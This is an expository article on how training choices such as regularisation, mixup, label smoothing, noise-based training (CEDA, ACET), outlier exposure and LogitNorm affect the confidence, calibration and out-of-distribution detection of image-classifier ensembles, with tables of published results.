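An ensemble can only average its members' confidences, which depend on how the members were trained. Some training choices, such as dropout, weight decay and random changes to the training images, change confidence as a side effect. Since 2018, researchers have also designed training methods specifically to lower confidence on unfamiliar images.

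### Weak and strong regularisation

Regularisation refers to measures that stop a network from fitting its training images too closely. Njieutcheu Tassi used strong regularisation for his main tests on noisy, swapped and out-of-distribution images, then retrained the large networks with weak regularisation.

| Setting | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout before the fully connected layers | 1% | 50% |
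| Dropout before the pooling layers | none | 5% |
| Random rotation | none | up to 45° either way |
| Random shift | none | up to 5 pixels either way |
| Random scaling | none | 0.9 to 1.2 times |
| Random shear | none | 0.1 |
| Added Gaussian noise, standard deviation | none | up to 0.5 |

Under the strong settings, training distorts each picture differently every time and randomly drops about half of the network's features before the final layers. The network can seldom fit such images perfectly, so enlarging its logits helps less. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues found in their 2022 comparison of the two regimes that stronger regularisation makes the logits smaller.

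The next table shows how this affects ensembles of 20 networks on ordinary test images. The first figure in each cell is for weak regularisation and the second for strong.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.02% → 90.15% | 89.26% → 83.48% | 2.47% → 6.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.52% → 92.99% | 94.72% → 86.87% | 1.39% → 6.34% |
| MNIST | 99.62% → 99.11% | 99.50% → 98.25% | 0.34% → 1.12% |
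| GTSRB | 97.24% → 94.68% | 96.03% → 92.55% | 1.54% → 2.59% |

Strong regularisation lowered confidence and worsened calibration on every dataset, and it improved accuracy only on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened most for methods that disturb a network's features. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Monte Carlo averaging rose from 4.98% to 20.49%.

Confidence on correctly classified images also fell for the clothing networks, from about 97% to 78% with Monte Carlo dropout but only from 99% to 95% with the plain ensemble. The digit ensemble's confidence stayed at 99%.

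Strong regularisation sometimes lowered and sometimes raised confidence on images that should get low confidence. It made the CIFAR-10 and clothing ensembles less confident about CIFAR-100 photographs, but it made the digit ensemble more confident about them. It also made the clothing ensemble more confident about swapped and noisy images. For digit networks with Monte Carlo dropout, it lowered confidence on the photographs and raised it on noise.

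One possible reason is that the strong settings never train a network to be unsure. They add noise to a training picture but keep its label, which rewards a confident answer to a noisy picture. Random shifts likewise reward confidence when an object's parts are not in their usual place, and a swapped image is an extreme shift.

The largest reported effect was on CIFAR-100 photographs, where the CIFAR-10 ensemble averaged about 38% confidence with strong regularisation and 99% with weak regularisation. This result is also the hardest to believe. An average of 99% would require almost all 20 networks to agree with near-certainty on almost every photograph, yet the same ensemble averaged only 89% on CIFAR-10's own test images. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 76% on CIFAR-100. A difference in how the software prepared the photographs might explain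 the 99%, and it would be unwise to expect such a large effect elsewhere.

Njieutcheu Tassi recommends strong regularisation for safety-critical uses. That advice fits his photograph classifiers better than his clothing classifiers, because strong regularisation would have made the clothing ensemble more confident on two of the three kinds of difficult image.

### Mixup and label smoothing in ensembles

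Two other common training techniques change the labels. Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Label smoothing keeps the image unchanged but takes a little probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. Both techniques penalise near-certain predictions, which helps when a single network is overconfident.

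Correcting overconfidence can go too far in an ensemble. Suppose five networks are each right 95% of the time and have an average confidence of 95%. If averaging their probabilities raises accuracy to 97%, the ensemble is underconfident by at least two points, because its confidence cannot exceed the networks' average. Any disagreement between the networks widens the gap. If their average confidence had been 98%, the networks would have been overconfident, and averaging could have reduced that overconfidence.

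*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) measured how combining ensembles with mixup, a form of data augmentation, affects calibration. The table shows results for deep ensembles on ordinary and corrupted test images.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Without mixup | 96.66% | 0.78% | 76.80% | 9.8% |
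| CIFAR-10 | With mixup | 97.11% | 6.15% | 83.33% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Without mixup | 82.7% | 2.1% | 54.1% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | With mixup | 83.90% | 9.42% | 61.02% | 8.9% |

Mixup made the ensembles more accurate, but it also made them underconfident, which left them far worse calibrated on ordinary images. It improved calibration on corrupted images, probably because corruption offsets underconfidence, as Hekler and colleagues found for newer pretrained networks. The corrupted images still show known classes, so the improvement may not extend to pure noise or to objects outside those classes.

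The same paper tested AugMix, which alters training images heavily but keeps their labels. AugMix gave deep ensembles the best calibration of the augmentation methods compared, on both ordinary and corrupted images. The paper also proposed CAMixup, a version of mixup that adjusts to each class. CAMixup corrected the underconfidence, but the benefit was clearer for BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, than for deep ensembles.

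Label smoothing should cause the same problem. If every network reproduces its smoothed targets exactly, each has a confidence of 0.91, and so does the ensemble, even if the ensemble is right 97% of the time. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2021 study which found that temperature scaling improves calibration less after training with regularisers of this kind.

### Calibrating after averaging

The underconfidence does not depend on mixup. According to Fredsgaard and Schmidt, Wu and Gales showed in 2021 that an ensemble of individually calibrated networks need not be calibrated and can be underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt confirmed this with four wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. Fitting a temperature to each network improved that network's calibration but worsened the ensemble's.

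The remedy is to fit one temperature to the whole ensemble's predictions. An engineer can divide every network's logits by this temperature and then average the probabilities, or average first and rescale the result, as Rahaman and Thiery proposed. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the two versions perform about equally well. A shared temperature improved the calibration of their image, text and tabular classifiers, though often only modestly, and it sometimes harmed their molecular graph classifier.

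They found a similar pattern for weight decay. The best value was 0.00075 for a single CIFAR-10 network and 0.00056 for the ensemble of four. The weaker setting lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% and left its error at about 4.1%. Training lasted longer when they stopped it based on the ensemble's performance instead of each network's own. The individual networks generally became worse calibrated, but the ensemble made fewer errors.

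Ensembles tuned in this way can therefore contain members that are more overconfident than engineers would accept in a single network. On familiar images, disagreement between members offsets their overconfidence, but it cannot do so when all the members assign a noise image to the same class.

A shared temperature below 1 corrects an underconfident ensemble but also raises its confidence on noise, where the order of rescaling and averaging may matter more than on test images. If four of five networks choose one class and the fifth chooses another, each with a confidence of 0.99, their averaged confidence is 0.79. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the average raises it to 0.94. Applying the same temperature to each network before averaging gives only 0.80, because the networks become almost certain but still split four to one. Rescaling before averaging should therefore be safer on images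 that divide confident networks, although a measurement on noise would have to confirm this.

### Penalising confidence on noise

All of these techniques use only familiar images, so they influence the response to noise indirectly. In 2018, Hein and colleagues instead showed networks noise during training and penalised confident answers to it. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), minimises

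average cross-entropy on training images + λ × average of log(confidence) on noise images

The logarithm of the confidence is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and −2.30 when it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.10, so the second term rewards spreading probability evenly across the classes. With λ = 1, half of every training batch is noise, of the same blurred kind used to test ordinary networks.

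Random samples cover only a tiny part of the space of noise images, and a network can learn to give them low confidence while still giving high confidence to nearby images. The second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), therefore searches around each noise image and applies the penalty to the image it finds on which the network is most confident. The search takes 40 small steps and can change each pixel value by at most 0.3, the same limit as in the tests of ordinary networks. It slows training about as much as ordinary adversarial training does.

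The table gives average confidence for the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise made as in training | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst images found near that noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
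| ImageNet classes unlike those of CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

CEDA and ACET both reached the lowest possible confidence on noise without losing confidence or accuracy on familiar images. The test error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. Only ACET also resisted a search for high-confidence images near the noise, even though the search took five times as many steps at test time as in training.

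### How far training on noise carries over

The results in the lower half of the table are less encouraging. Confidence fell sharply on house numbers but did not fall at all on CIFAR-100, classrooms or other ImageNet photographs, which are ordinary pictures showing objects outside the listed classes.

In networks trained on other datasets, how much ACET lowered confidence depended on how closely the unfamiliar images resembled the training images. For the house-number network, ACET cut average confidence from 72.2% to 14.8% on classrooms and from 73.2% to 43.5% on CIFAR-10. For the digit network, it cut average confidence from 49.2% to 10.1% on greyscale photographs and from 65.4% to 23.9% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits.

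A network can avoid the penalty by recognising a property that the noise has and the training images lack. A photograph of a classroom lacks the outlines of house numbers, so a network trained on house numbers may treat it much like noise. The same photograph has edges and textures like those in CIFAR-10 images, and nothing in the training discourages a network trained on CIFAR-10 from classifying it confidently.

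Even for noise, the 10% figure is favourable, because the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. A harder test used uniform noise that had been multiplied and then brought back into the valid range. Ordinary networks were nearly always more than 95% confident on these images. ACET's protection extended to this unseen type of noise, but unevenly. The share of images above 95% confidence was 0% for the digit and CIFAR-100 networks, 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for house numbers.

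ACET also raised the multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network, but the multiplier stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

### Real images as outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed at about the same time, uses real pictures in place of noise. Engineers take a large existing collection of images that belong to none of the classifier's classes and train the network to give them a uniform prediction. The extra loss is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities:

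−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K) / K

For ten classes, this penalty is 2.30 when the prediction is uniform and 6.12 when the network gives one class 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the others. It depends on all the class probabilities, whereas CEDA's penalty depends only on the largest. Both are smallest when the prediction is uniform.

Real photographs contain edges, textures and objects, so training on them as outliers can lower a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on the kinds of unfamiliar images that noise training does not affect. However, the results depend on which photographs are in the collection. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it makes no assumption about which unfamiliar images will turn up. A network trained to have low confidence on photographs of furniture and landscapes may not have low confidence on heavy sensor noise. Test results can also overstate how well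 the method works if the test images resemble the outliers used in training. The collection must also exclude images of the known classes, or the network will learn to assign low confidence to some of its correct answers.

### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues proposed LogitNorm, a loss that needs no outliers. Enlarging the logits does not reduce this loss. It works in three steps, shown here for the logits (2, 1, 0).

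First, it computes the length of the logit vector, √(2² + 1² + 0²) = 2.24. Next, it divides the logits by this length and by a fixed temperature τ. With τ = 0.04, the value Wei and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the result is (22.4, 11.2, 0), and every logit vector ends up with a length of 25. Finally, it applies softmax and cross-entropy as usual:

loss = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖)) ]

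Here z_y is the logit of the true class and ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector. The logits (4, 2, 0) give the same loss as (2, 1, 0), so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction.

The temperature τ has to be small. With τ = 1 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80, so the true class could never get a probability above 45%. Wei and colleagues chose τ using Gaussian noise as validation data, so the method does use some unfamiliar images, although the network never trains on them.

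After training, they drop the normalisation and apply softmax to the raw logits. They measure detection by the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The table gives this rate for a 40-layer wide residual network.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.3% | 8.0% |
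| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 60.2% | 31.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 49.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 79.8% | 58.5% |

The average rate over six sets fell by 33.87 points. The abstract's larger figure, a fall in the average rate of up to 42.30 points, comes from a single pair, CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Accuracy hardly changed (94.75% against 94.69%), and two other network designs showed similar gains. On CIFAR-100 the benefit was smaller, and for photographs of places it almost disappeared.

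### Low confidence on familiar images too

LogitNorm makes a network less confident about everything. Before any correction, its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for cross-entropy. Because accuracy was near 95%, an error that large must come mostly from underconfidence, and it implies an average confidence of roughly 28% on familiar images. Average confidence was close to 10% for most of the unfamiliar images, but this alone overstates the improvement because confidence on familiar images was also low.

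The useful change is in the relative length of the logit vectors. Wei and colleagues report the average lengths for CIFAR-10 and for images of house numbers, along with those from a simpler alternative that adds a length penalty to the usual loss.

| Training | Familiar images | House numbers | Ratio | False-positive rate, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
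| Penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% |

The penalty made the logits nearly as small as LogitNorm did, but it shrank them equally for familiar and unfamiliar images and made detection worse than with cross-entropy. Large logits alone therefore don't explain why unfamiliar images are hard to detect.

Because of this ratio, the advantage should remain after recalibration. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 allows a confidence of at most 35%, and one of length 0.49 at most 16%. A temperature of 0.3, which multiplies the logits by 3.3, would raise these limits to 95% and 38%. This correction makes the network suitably confident about familiar images and also raises its confidence on house numbers, but a wide gap remains. Temperature scaling lowered LogitNorm's ECE to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% that cross-entropy reached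 with the same correction.

### Feature collapse and the extended version

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, describe two ways that the features from which the last layer computes the logits can collapse under LogitNorm. In dimensional collapse, the features of the training images vary along only a few directions, which leaves much of the network's capacity to describe an image unused. In origin collapse, the features of unfamiliar images cluster near zero. Origin collapse also happens with cross-entropy, but the researchers argue that LogitNorm encourages it.

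Their argument is that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector, so LogitNorm in effect scales each image by how far its features lie from a single point, the origin. Ding and colleagues replace this with the average distance to the decision boundaries, the surfaces on which the predicted class ties with another class:

D = average over the other classes of (logit gap to that class / ‖w_top − w_other‖)

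Here w_top and w_other are the last-layer weight vectors of the two classes. The new loss divides the logits by D before softmax. It needs no separate temperature, presumably because the network can adjust the scale itself. For example, doubling the last layer's weights and constants doubles the logits but leaves D unchanged.

D is zero wherever all the classes tie. In an 18-layer residual network with 512 features and ten classes, these points form a space of 503 dimensions, whereas LogitNorm's scaling factor is smallest at one point. The researchers think this is why the features no longer collapse. Their measurements show the variation spread over more directions, but the argument from dimensions is more an intuition than a proof about training.

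Ding and colleagues published the method at the CVPR conference in 2026. The table gives AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images by softmax confidence. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, and "far" ones do not.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
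| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

Both losses helped with far images on all four datasets. With near images, LogitNorm did worse than cross-entropy on three of the four, and the extended version did slightly worse on two. Ding and colleagues note that such drops in performance are common among methods that change training. Their comparison includes CIDER, which trains features to form tight, well-separated clusters, and NPOS, which generates artificial outliers. On near images for CIFAR-100, scored by the distance to the nearest training features, CIDER reached 73.1% and NPOS 78.4%, compared with 80.2% for plain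 cross-entropy.

The extended loss also made the choice of detection score almost irrelevant on CIFAR-10. On far out-of-distribution images, six scores ranged from 86.5% to 93.2% with cross-entropy, and from 96.6% to 96.9% with the extended loss. LogitNorm works badly with some scores, such as ReAct, which clips unusually large features. The extended loss kept accuracy close to that of ordinary cross-entropy training. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.1% for both, and 94.8% for LogitNorm.

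The extended version has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.8% on CIFAR-10, but only if the software also divides by D when classifying new images. With raw logits, its ECE is 26.7%, compared with 3.3% for cross-entropy. The paper's claim of the lowest error under every kind of scaling does not match its own table.

Dividing by D at test time also removes information. If an unfamiliar image's features point in the same direction as a familiar image's but are half as long, its logits and its D are both about half as large, so the division makes the two predictions almost identical. The divided output is calibrated on familiar images, but short features do not lower its confidence. A single temperature fitted to the raw logits would keep the difference in length.

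### Adversarially robust networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski et al., 2022) compared 71 robust models, adversarially trained on slightly altered images, with ordinary counterparts. The robust models were much less overconfident, even on unaltered images. One plausible reason is that a network can rarely fit the altered images perfectly, so larger logits reduce its training loss less, as with strong regularisation. But the altered images lie close to familiar ones and keep their labels, so adversarial training does not directly train a network to be less confident on noise.

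ACET trains on altered noise, and Hein and colleagues found that this also lowered confidence on altered photographs, which the network had never seen. Average confidence on these photographs fell from 100% to 36.9% for house numbers and from 100% to 63.3% for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC for telling altered photographs from unaltered ones rose from 3.4% to only 51.2%, which is no better than chance.

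### The same methods in ensembles

Researchers have tested ensembles with different regularisation strengths, mixup, AugMix, weight decay, early stopping and shared temperatures. The published figures for CEDA, ACET, LogitNorm and its extension, however, come from single networks. Wei and colleagues repeated their training five times and Ding and colleagues three times, but they averaged the networks' evaluation scores, not their predictions.

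If every network trained on noise with ACET gives 10% confidence on a noise image, averaging their probabilities leaves it at 10%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, ACET left the average confidence at 76%, and an ensemble could lower this to the extent that its members choose different classes. The two methods could complement each other, because noise training works even when all the networks would otherwise make the same mistake, and averaging doesn't require knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images look like.

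LogitNorm might make logit averaging less risky. The mean of several vectors is never longer than their average length, so if every member's logits for an unfamiliar image have a length of 0.49, the mean logits have a length of at most 0.49, which keeps confidence at or below 16% with ten classes. This limit fails if a few members still produce very long logit vectors for some images. LogitNorm does not rule this out, because it does not constrain the length of the raw logits. The heavy noise on which logit averaging did worst would be the obvious place to check for such vectors.
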